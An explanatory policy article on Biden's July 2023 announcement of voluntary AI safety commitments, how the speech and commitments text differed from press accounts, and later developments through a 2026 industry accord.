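# Biden's July 2023 remarks on AI companies' voluntary commitments and the lessons of social media

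## What Biden said, and where the line about social media came from

On July 21, 2023, President Joe Biden announced that seven American companies had made voluntary commitments on the safety of artificial intelligence. These were promises to the government that carried no legal penalty if broken. Biden spoke for under six minutes. Toward the end, he said social media had shown "the harm that powerful technology can do" when "the right safeguards" are missing. The same day, the White House published the eight commitments in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* ("the commitments document"). Its wording differs from Biden's in a few places, and press reports obscured some of the differences.

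All seven companies worked on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or video. Most people had encountered it through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. By the spring, Americans were worrying about plagiarism and lost jobs because of ChatGPT, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Bruce Reed, a White House deputy chief of staff who was developing the administration's AI strategy. On May 4 Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met four chief executives. Biden "dropped by", according to the White House (2023) summary, to tell them that companies had to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. The profile of Reed adds that officials told the companies to come back in a month with ideas for rules, and that Reed's office then worked with them on a text they might accept. That work led to the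 July announcement.

### The speech

Biden spoke in the Roosevelt Room from 1:18 to 1:24 p.m., according to the White House transcript. Each company sent one executive. The July names and titles below come from the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and the May names come from the White House summary.

| Company | July 21 | May 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Adam Selipsky, chief executive of Amazon Web Services | nobody |
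| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Dario Amodei |
| Google | Kent Walker, president of global affairs | Sundar Pichai, chief executive |
| Inflection AI | Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive and cofounder | nobody |
| Meta | Nick Clegg, president of global affairs | nobody |
| Microsoft | Brad Smith, vice chair and president | Satya Nadella, chairman and chief executive |
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman, president and cofounder | Sam Altman, chief executive |

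Biden said that he and Harris had met "these leaders" two months earlier and that most of them had come back. This is true of the companies, four of which had sent someone in May, but not of the individuals, since only Amodei attended both meetings. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) repeated the error, reporting that Biden and Harris had met "many of the executives" in May.

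Biden began with what his administration had already done. He mentioned the "AI Bill of Rights" of October 2022, a blueprint for protecting the public from harmful automated systems, and a February 2023 executive order against algorithms that discriminate. An executive order is a president's binding instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it.

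Biden then grouped the new promises under safety, security and trust. Safety covered testing systems, assessing their risks and publishing the results. Security covered guarding models against cyberattack, managing risks to national security and sharing good practice across the industry. Trust covered labeling altered or AI-generated content, working against bias, strengthening privacy and protecting children. Outside these categories, he added that the companies would use AI on problems "from cancer to climate change" and invest in education and jobs. The commitments document's summary of safety also lists external testing, which Biden did not mention.

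Biden's closing argument takes a little over two minutes, according to the timestamps in a separate transcript by the transcription company Rev, *President Biden Delivers Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Transcript* (2023). He began by saying there would be more change in the next ten years, or even the next few, than in the last fifty. He then delivered the sentence about social media and immediately recalled that, at the State of the Union, he had asked Congress to strictly limit the collection of personal data, ban targeted advertising to children, and require companies to put health and safety first. After that, he turned to the dangers of AI, saying it could threaten democracy and disrupt jobs. He called the commitments "a promising step" but said managing the risk would take "some new laws, regulations, and oversight". He promised executive action within weeks, legislation with both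 parties, and a common international framework with allies.

Biden was quite specific about what he wanted from Congress on data and children, an agenda for social media companies, but vague about what he wanted on AI. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, was more definite. He told Axios that the government needed legislation to build up its expertise and to gain the authority "to hold the private sector accountable", as quoted by Sebastian Smith (2023) of Agence France-Presse (AFP) in *Biden secures tech safety pledges over 'enormous' AI risks*.

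Biden also did not say what harm social media had done, and nobody got the chance to ask. David Smith (2023), who covered the event for the rest of the press, noted in *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023* that one reporter called out a question about Chinese hacking of cabinet officials and that Biden kept walking. A speech Biden gave in April makes clearer what harm he had in mind.

### Earlier versions of the line

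On April 4, 2023, Biden opened a meeting of the scientists and engineers who advise the president with nearly the same sentence. In *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*, Biden (2023) said social media had "already shown us the harm that powerful technologies can do" without the right safeguards. His next sentence, which he left out in June and July, described harm to "the mental health and self-images and feelings and hopelessness, especially among young people". He then numbered his three requests to Congress and said they came from his State of the Union address of February 7.

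Biden did make two of the three requests in the address. In the transcript, which includes White House corrections, he asks for a law to stop technology companies collecting data on children and teenagers, to ban targeted advertising to children, and to tighten the limits on the data that companies collect about everyone. The passage on social media doesn't mention putting health and safety first. A version of that request appears in a White House fact sheet from the same day, *In State of the Union, President Biden to Outline Vision* (2023), in which the administration wanted platforms to put young people's privacy and wellbeing above profit when designing their products. The third request was therefore administration policy in February, but Biden later cited it as if he had said it in the address, and in a broader form. The fact sheet concerned online services and young people, while in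 April he wanted technology companies to put health and safety first "in the products that they build", without mentioning age.

These points began as social media policy. In the mental health section of the February address, Biden accused social media companies of experimenting on children for profit. He had made the same accusation in his first State of the Union, in March 2022, about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *Biden Calls For Limits on Children's Data Collection for Ads* (2022) reports that he also asked then for stronger privacy protections and a ban on targeted advertising to children. CyberScoop notes that he returned to the theme in a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed in January 2023. By April he had a stock example and list of demands, which he applied to AI.

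Biden used them again on June 20, at the Fairmont hotel in San Francisco, before a closed meeting with academics and critics of the industry. In *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he follows the social media line directly with "That's why I said at the State of the Union" and the same three items, which he calls "privacy legislation". A month later he made the same requests, but replaced "That's why" with "And" and left out the word "privacy". Someone who heard only the July speech could easily think the three requests were proposals about AI.

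Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, cofounders of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, were already making the comparison in talks and private briefings. They called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI and the new generative systems the second. Social media counted as the first, according to The Connector's *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right*, because algorithms had been choosing which photo or video would keep each user scrolling. Harris and his colleagues brought this argument to the White House that spring, according to the profile of Reed. One unnamed participant said Harris told Reed, "When society had our first battle with AI over social media, we lost."

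Reed was receptive. He had helped set up Harris's center in 2018 and had advised Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. Harris and Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, both met Biden in San Francisco in June, according to press coverage collected in the White House's *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023). This is good evidence of who was pressing the comparison on the administration, but weak evidence of who wrote the sentence, because the profile dates the briefing only to the spring and it may have come after the April 4 remarks.

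Biden came closer to the Harris and Raskin version in the autumn. In July he had treated social media as a lesson from a different technology, but on October 30, 2023, in *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he directly blamed AI for part of the damage social media was already doing. In a passage that the blog lcbackerblog (2023) reproduces, he said that AI "makes social media more addictive" by using teenagers' personal data to work out what will keep them on their devices, and he again said their mental health was at risk.

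### The exact words

The White House transcript is the text to quote, though it has at least one doubtful line. It gives Biden's opening joke as "If any of you think I'm Abe Lincoln, blame it on the AI." Rev's transcript has "Any mistake I make, blame it on the AI", which makes more sense. David Smith, who was in the room and found the joke unclear, heard much the same as Rev's version. The two transcripts agree on the phrases that people later quoted, including "the right safeguards", "don't have to, but can pose" and "a promising step".

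The phrase "only a first step" comes from the commitments document, not from Biden. The document describes the promises as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Bloomberg Government attributed "only the first step" to Biden in a paraphrase, while Michigan Public (2023) correctly credited a similar phrase to the White House.

The document's wording is tougher than Biden's. It names binding obligations as the goal, and its next sentence calls for "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement", while Biden's spoken list ended at oversight. His phrase "a promising step" was also kinder to the executives standing beside him. Anyone who credits the speech with a demand for binding, enforceable rules is therefore quoting the document. Still, the gap is not enormous, since Biden asked for new laws in his next sentence and both texts came from the White House on the same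 day.

Reporters cut the warning about democracy more heavily. Biden said that people must be "clear-eyed and vigilant" about the threats that emerging technologies "can pose — don't have to, but can pose" to "our democracy and our values". The Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others agree to AI safeguards* shortened this to "the threats emerging technologies can pose", as did a blog post by the law firm WilmerHale, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). That version keeps the word "can", so the threat remains a possibility, but it drops "don't have to" and the reference to democracy. Reuters' *OpenAI, Google, others pledge to watermark AI content for safety* (Bartz and Hu, 2023) kept the reference to democracy but wrote of "the threats from emerging technologies", which makes the threats sound like a settled fact. Bloomberg Government stopped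 at "the threats". The *New York Times* kept the whole qualifier in a report that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*.

The qualifier is worth keeping because it matches what Biden said elsewhere. When a reporter asked him on April 4 whether AI was dangerous, he answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be." He treated the harm from social media, mainly to young people's minds, as proven, and compared it to harm he thought AI could do, mainly to democracy and jobs.

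AFP changed the social media line itself, printing "without the safeguards in place" where Biden had said "without the right safeguards". Read strictly, Biden's wording allows that social media had some protections, but the wrong ones, while AFP's suggests that the protections were missing. The difference is minor. Biden himself went from "the right safeguards" to "Absent safeguards" within two sentences in April, and both the Associated Press and Good Morning America's *Biden White House, tech companies launch new safeguards around emerging AI technology* (2023) printed the July line correctly. AFP's explanation of the line is a bigger departure. It says Biden cautioned against a repeat of social media's rise, which it says led to concern about "mental health and misinformation". Biden's April remarks support the point about mental health, but they mention disinformation as a risk of AI.

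## What the seven companies promised, and how it was received

The White House's commitments document contains eight promises, each with a one-sentence heading and details that show how much each company could decide for itself. The full text is in the policy database AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House also issued a shorter fact sheet the same day. Its wording is looser and sometimes broader, so it matters which of the two a commentator is quoting.

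### The eight commitments

The companies first promised to red-team every major public release of a new model within scope, using their own staff and independent experts. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm, for example by trying to get weapon-making instructions out of a chatbot. The testers would check whether a model could help with hacking or with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, whether it could control physical systems or copy itself, and whether it showed bias. The companies also promised to research how models reach decisions and how to make them harder to misuse.

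This is the most detailed of the eight promises, but it doesn't connect the test results to a decision about release. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, pointed out that companies did not have to brief senior managers on the results before a launch or let outsiders test the final version of a model rather than an earlier one. The promise itself doesn't specify that testing comes before release, though the fact sheet does.

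On information sharing, the companies agreed to "work toward" telling each other and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They firmly committed only to setting up or joining a forum for developing shared safety standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum five days later. However, the document says only that such a forum "can" help members exchange information about risks, so a company could join and tell its rivals nothing without breaking its commitment.

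The third promise was to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. In the Center for a New American Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Tim Fist, a fellow at the Washington think tank, compares the weights to a software file holding billions or trillions of numbers. Anyone with the file can run the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards. The companies agreed to limit access to staff who need it, run a program to detect insider threats, and store the weights securely, but they didn't agree on a required level of security. They already had an interest in protecting their intellectual property, according to the *New York Times* report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

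The promise covers theft and leaks but not deliberate release. This mattered most for Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama 2 model that week. The fact sheet adds only that companies should release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Paul Scharre of CNAS called that line "a gaping hole" and noted that an uncensored version of one Llama 2 variant appeared online within a day.

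The companies also promised to use bounties, contests or prizes to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, though this commitment doesn't cover fixing them. A company that already had a program paying people to find software bugs could comply by adding its AI systems to it.

The fifth promise was to mark AI-generated audio and visual content so that people can recognize it. Companies could embed a watermark in the content, provide provenance data recording where it came from, or do both. The mark had to identify the service or model but not the user, and each company would provide a tool for checking whether its system had made a particular item. The promise covered only systems introduced after a company had developed its marking method, and it set no deadline for developing one. It also left out text. Caleb Withers of CNAS called this a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems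 of the time mostly worked with text. Withers also warned that people can generally defeat a watermark by editing the content.

The companies promised to publish a report with each significant new model in scope, covering the model's capabilities, limitations, appropriate and inappropriate uses, and effects on fairness and bias. The report would include safety evaluations, but would give results on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". This exception is reasonable because a full account of how a model helped to design a pathogen could help someone make one. But the company decides what is responsible to disclose, and it could use the exception to hide an embarrassing result.

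The last two promises are the vaguest, and it is hard to think of anything a company could do that would clearly break either. In one, companies promised to prioritize research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and committed "generally" to aims such as empowering their trust and safety teams and protecting children. In the other, they promised to develop frontier systems, the most capable of their time, to help with tasks such as limiting climate change, detecting cancer early and countering cyberattacks, and to support education and training.

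### Which models, and for how long

Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document lists OpenAI's GPT-4 and DALL-E 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan as not qualifying. This restriction affects five of the eight promises: red-teaming, protecting model weights, bounties, marking AI-generated content and public reports. Biden said the companies would implement the commitments immediately, but on July 21 none of those five applied to any model the public could use.

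The word "current" is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the promises would come to cover most strong new models as the technology improved. If it means the time of each release, only a model that beat every rival would count, and a company in second place could keep releasing models without testing any of them. The named examples favor the July 2023 reading. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine also read the clause this way in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), describing the promises as covering the next generation of models. Even on that reading, a company whose best model trailed GPT-4 could improve it a great deal without the promises applying.

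Fist thought the most powerful models were important to cover, and that the seven companies included most of those able to build them. Far more companies can build narrower systems, so getting promises from all of them would have been nearly impossible. In a July 24 letter, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2023) asked the administration to extend the commitments to less capable models, because wide use can make those the most frequent source of misuse. Warner's point is strong for anyone who takes the social media comparison seriously, since social media became a concern because so many people used it, not because its technology was advanced.

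The companies intended the promises to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause doesn't specify which country's regulations would count or who would decide. In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, Morar and Trivedi (2023) warned that American legislation "may be a long time coming". In the meantime, they wanted timelines, independent audits and consequences for failure.

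The document has none of these, and the White House named no one to check or enforce the promises. O'Brien and Miller noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without identifying the third party. The closest thing to an example was a hacking convention in Las Vegas that August where, according to Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), some of the companies would have their systems tested.

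### The speech, the text and social media

Biden described the promises more generously than the text supports. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he says companies will make the results of their risk assessments public, with no exception for dangerous capabilities. He also speaks of labeling "content that has been altered or AI-generated", while the actual promise covers only AI-generated audio and visual content. The fact sheet also uses "content" without these limits. Biden overstated the promises in smaller ways too. What he called "rooting out bias" is mostly research and reporting in the text, and the companies promised to support training but not to invest in "new jobs", as he said.

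There is a bigger gap between the promises and the social media example. The harms and remedies Biden had named that year concerned data collection, targeted advertising and young people's mental health. The commitments document doesn't mention advertising or mental health. It mentions privacy as a research topic and again, next to "protecting children", in the list of things the companies commit to "generally". No company promised to collect less data or to study its chatbot's effects on teenagers. The law firm Kelley Drye wrote in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* that there also seemed to be no promises about the data companies use to train their models.

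The administration did take a lesson about timing from social media. Zients, the chief of staff, said in Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023) that "we've got to move fast — we cannot chase this technology". The promise to test models before release fits that lesson. Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights praised it for that reason, telling VentureBeat that it was better than waiting for problems to arise "in the wild". The comparison with social media is a decent argument for acting early, but it does much less to explain the specific promises, whose most detailed passages are about weapons, hacking and stolen models.

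### The reaction in July 2023

Nearly everyone called the commitments a first step, including people who disagreed about what should come next. Nick Clegg of Meta called them an "important first step" and a model for other governments. Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI called them a "small but positive first step". OpenAI said they added "specific and concrete practices" to the debate over new laws. Microsoft, in *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023), endorsed all eight and added several of its own. Its president, Brad Smith, also supported licensing for the most capable models.

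The Center for Data Innovation, which favored light regulation, argued in *Starting With Private Sector Commitments* (2023) that governments and companies can write and revise voluntary promises much faster than laws, and that the European Union should follow the American example instead of passing its AI Act. By contrast, Scharre at CNAS said the commitments "must lead towards future binding regulations".

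Suleyman also called it "a pretty significant commitment" for a company to let red-teamers try to break its models and then share the methods with other developers (Associated Press report, published by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald as *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards*, 2023). That would have been significant, but in the text the companies agreed only to work toward sharing. Experts told the *New York Times* that the companies' practices already reflected the promises, and the paper called the rules largely "the lowest common denominator". Bloomberg Government's coverage was slightly more favorable. It reported that the package formalized and expanded some existing measures, but that companies had to report risks such as bias, not eliminate them.

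Critics also objected to who had taken part in the talks. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said a "closed-door deliberation" with companies would never produce promises that threatened their business models. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, told NPR that established firms could shape such rules to suit themselves while newcomers had no say. The Associated Press listed subjects the commitments left out, including jobs, competition, copyright and the environmental impact of building models.

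The most common complaint was that nobody could enforce the promises. In *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), the privacy advocacy group EPIC called for "meaningful, enforceable guardrails" from Congress and regulators. Others brought up the industry's record. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, who had met Biden in June, said history suggested that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. Accountable Tech welcomed the promises in its *Statement on Big Tech Companies’ Commitment to Voluntary AI Safeguards* (2023) but made much the same point. This argument is awkward for the White House because Biden was using the technology industry's failures to introduce promises from the same industry, and two of the signers, Meta and Google, ran some of the largest social media platforms.

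Kelley Drye disputed that the promises were unenforceable. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it had already brought cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy and advertising codes. Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, added that the promised tests and reports would give the agency evidence. Nonnecke also thought voluntary disclosure might work sooner than a legal mandate, because a court had struck down a Maryland law requiring online platforms to publish information about political ads.

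This partly answers the critics, because the FTC would need a promise clear enough to break. The promise on public reports may be clear enough, but the one on societal research almost certainly isn't. Kelley Drye conceded that the wording left "wiggle room" and did not think FTC action could replace legislation.

Zients didn't really dispute the complaint either. He told NPR that the administration would use "every lever" it had to enforce the commitments, but that "we do need legislation". He called the promises "a good start", but "just a start". He told Axios that a law was needed to "hardwire these actions so that they're enduring".

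### Nine more signers

In September 2023 the White House announced that eight more companies had signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. It called the commitments a "bridge to government action".

These companies signed a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Its scope clause covers any new model that is more powerful overall than the signing company's own best model, whereas the July clause used the industry frontier as the threshold. This was a sensible change, since several of the newcomers might never have built anything stronger than GPT-4, and the July clause could have committed them to little. But the new text also gave companies more discretion. They had to give attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and the text included a new sentence on companies'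 differing responsibilities.

Some of the promises still don't suit every company. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that strict security for model weights makes little sense for a company that mostly doesn't develop models.

Sen. Mark Warner had pressed two of the eight, Scale AI and Stability AI, to take part. On August 16 his office announced letters to them and to other companies that had not taken part, including Apple, Midjourney, Mistral AI and Databricks (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2023). Scale AI and Stability AI signed the next month, but the letters may have had little to do with it, since Midjourney, Mistral AI and Databricks also received them and did not sign.

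Apple joined on July 26, 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence product, bringing the total to 16 companies. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) called the promises "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". It did not specify which of the two scope clauses Apple had accepted.

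## What companies and the government did next, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 Biden promised executive action within weeks and bipartisan legislation. He signed an executive order on October 30, about three months later. The legislation never came, and Axios (2026) reported that the United States still had no sweeping federal rules on AI as of September 2026.

### The executive order and its revocation

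Biden said the order built on the companies' commitments. The main difference was that the order was legally binding. It used the Defense Production Act, which Biden described as a power for the most urgent moments, such as a war or the development of Covid vaccines. The order required companies to tell the government about the large AI systems they were developing and share "rigorous independent test results". In July they had agreed only to "work toward" sharing information with governments.

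Biden also said at the signing that the order would make companies "prove" their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them. That claim went further than the duties he listed, which were to notify the government and hand over results. He didn't describe any step at which an official would approve or refuse a release. He said the Commerce Department would help develop standards for watermarks and labels on AI-generated content, but he didn't mention any duty for companies to use them.

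Before signing an AI order, Biden said twice that "we need Congress to act" and praised Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, for working on AI legislation. But his only specific requests to Congress were familiar ones about personal data and advertising to children, which had begun as social media policy.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, ending its binding rules after less than fifteen months. The New World quotes him saying later that he had "very proudly terminated Joe Biden's order on woke AI". That label could describe, at most, the parts on discrimination in areas such as housing and hiring, but the revocation also ended the reporting duties for powerful systems. Wang and colleagues point out that the voluntary commitments survived because they were the companies' own promises, so Trump had nothing to revoke.

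By June 2026 the Trump administration had still put export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of an OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). Executives at frontier AI companies told Politico that this case-by-case approach did more damage than anything the Biden administration had proposed. They have an interest in predictable rules, but the complaint was still striking because their industry had donated heavily to elect Trump.

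### Did the companies keep their word?

The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, so outsiders had to do it. In July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original companies what they had done, and all but Inflection AI replied. According to a summary by Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence on information sharing, public reports, and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses. Brandie Nonnecke, who had called the commitments a game changer a year earlier, was more resigned by then. In an extract from the article *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate*, she says that without comprehensive federal legislation, the best the country can do is demand that companies follow through.

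Wang and colleagues published a much more detailed check in August 2025. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the text, and scored all 16 companies on every one. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, so leaks and news reports did not count.

Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. The team calls this substantial agreement, but two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so the scorers evidently found many of the indicators hard to judge. The team attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments and to differences in how much detail companies published. All the researchers discussed the disputed scores until they agreed.

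The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with four points (13.3%), although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Inflection AI, at 36.7%, was the only one of the original seven to score below 66%.

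The averages for each commitment vary much more, and some are misleading without the detail behind them:

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Many companies got full marks because they made no audio or visual models; the eight that did averaged 83.9% |
| Public reports | 64% | All 16 reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations |
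| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection AI showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI tested for every risk on the list |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
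| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | Eleven companies scored zero, according to the paper's text |

The paper gives two averages for protecting model weights because it scores Palantir inconsistently. The average is 17% in the abstract, where Palantir counts as a zero, and 22.9% in the results section, where Palantir gets full marks, as it does in the score tables. The 17% figure fits the text better, since the text lists Palantir among the eleven companies that scored zero and says that no company got full marks, but protecting weights ranks last with either figure.

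The eleven companies that scored zero may still have protected their models. The researchers gave a zero when they found no adequate public evidence, and companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, the one on public reports. Companies also have good reason not to describe in detail how they guard their weights, because that could help someone steal them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but note that at least one company met each of the indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose more.

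The low score on rewards is harder to excuse, because a company that offers a bounty needs to advertise it to attract many reports. The gap in safety evaluations is also telling, because companies promised to publish them. The commitments document lets companies withhold results that would be irresponsible to disclose, but that exception seems unlikely to justify publishing no evaluations at all.

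Even these zeros don't prove that a company broke its promises, because the promises applied only to certain new models. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, partly because the July text names several, including GPT-4. But the text names them as the level a new model had to exceed to be covered, so some companies may have lost points for models their promises didn't cover.

The researchers scored generously in other places, giving credit for a constructive step even when the company was also doing something that worked against it. Meta earned the point for "protecting children" through its work with Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although the paper also says that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Biden had introduced the commitments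 with a warning about social media, and protecting children is the indicator closest to that warning, but Meta's point is almost no evidence of whether its AI products are safe for children.

Companies were even more generous when they assessed themselves. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues rejected this because they were looking for information shared beyond what was public. Salesforce cited its rewards for finding software bugs but didn't specify that they covered its AI systems. The researchers had more praise for a web page where Anthropic listed its commitments beside the actions it had taken on each.

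The scores also cannot measure whether the commitments changed anything, because there is no comparable measurement from before July 2023 and no way to know what the companies would have done without signing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers scored higher because their practices already fit the promises better. This would also explain why the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, took the top six places. Experts similarly told the *New York Times* in 2023 that the promises largely described what companies were already doing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signers publish a report after six months, partly to show what they have done differently.

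### The 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump held an event similar to Biden's in July 2023, where he and the leaders of six companies signed another voluntary agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" ("the 2026 accord"). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which by then owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Only SpaceX had not signed the 2023 commitments. The first four were among the original seven signatories, and Nvidia had joined in September 2023. Microsoft and Amazon attended the 2026 event but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

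Biden's staff had negotiated the 2023 commitments with the companies over several weeks. The 2026 accord came together faster, and the idea apparently came from industry. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before, a source told Semafor (Gold, 2026, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*). Stan cites reports that Zuckerberg pitched the idea at the dinner, which was for Chinese President Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text. If those reports are right, the head of the largest social media company wrote the successor to commitments that Biden had justified by pointing to social media.

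The one-page accord covers how companies check themselves. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, an Associated Press (AP) report (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), describes four voluntary steps, including building "robust internal controls", hiring an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and forming a board committee to evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. In *Read the deal* (2026), an earlier version of the AP report, Zuckerberg described this as "multiple layers" of auditing and controls. The phrase "This is a start" appears beside his name in Stan's headline.

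The outside auditor is an improvement on 2023, when nobody was assigned to check on the companies. It is also easier to tell whether a company has hired an auditor than whether it has "prioritized" research on societal risks. If the Federal Trade Commission can punish companies for deceptive promises, as the law firm Kelley Drye argued in 2023, it should have a stronger case when the promise is this specific.

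But the accord includes no stated consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding". He said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to oversee it within days. He praised the companies for "self-policing" but also told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). Policing oneself and policing each other are different arrangements, and the steps the Associated Press describes require only the first.

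The two agreements also differ on whether they should lead to law. The 2023 document described itself as a first step toward "binding obligations". The accord says only that "it may make sense" to turn its steps into law "over time". Trump was less enthusiastic about legislation on the day of the accord, promising never to "stifle the growth" of AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has signed both agreements, said the way to address the technology's risks was "still under discussion".

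In the Brookings Institution commentary *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This seems right, and the auditor doesn't solve the problem, because assessing whether a company's controls work means taking those controls as given. A company with modest controls could therefore pass easily. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) is less dismissive, arguing that self-regulation could work if backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

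The accord had defenders too. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. The case for the accord is strongest if there is no alternative, and on September 29 Congress had essentially none to offer.

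That day Sen. Mark Warner, who had pressed for wider commitments in 2023, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Sen. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). One objection is enough to defeat such a request, so the defeat doesn't show how the full Senate would have voted.

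Separate talks between the parties had also stalled, Everett and Gold (2026) reported that morning in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Two weeks earlier, the negotiators had been working on a draft far stronger than either voluntary agreement. It would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who joined Trump and the executives at the White House, promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

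### Whether the 2023 commitments still apply

The 2023 commitments are very probably still in effect by their own terms. The companies said they intended to follow them until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The 2026 accord is voluntary, so it can't count as a regulation. Biden's executive order might have counted as one for a few of the promises, but it is no longer in force.

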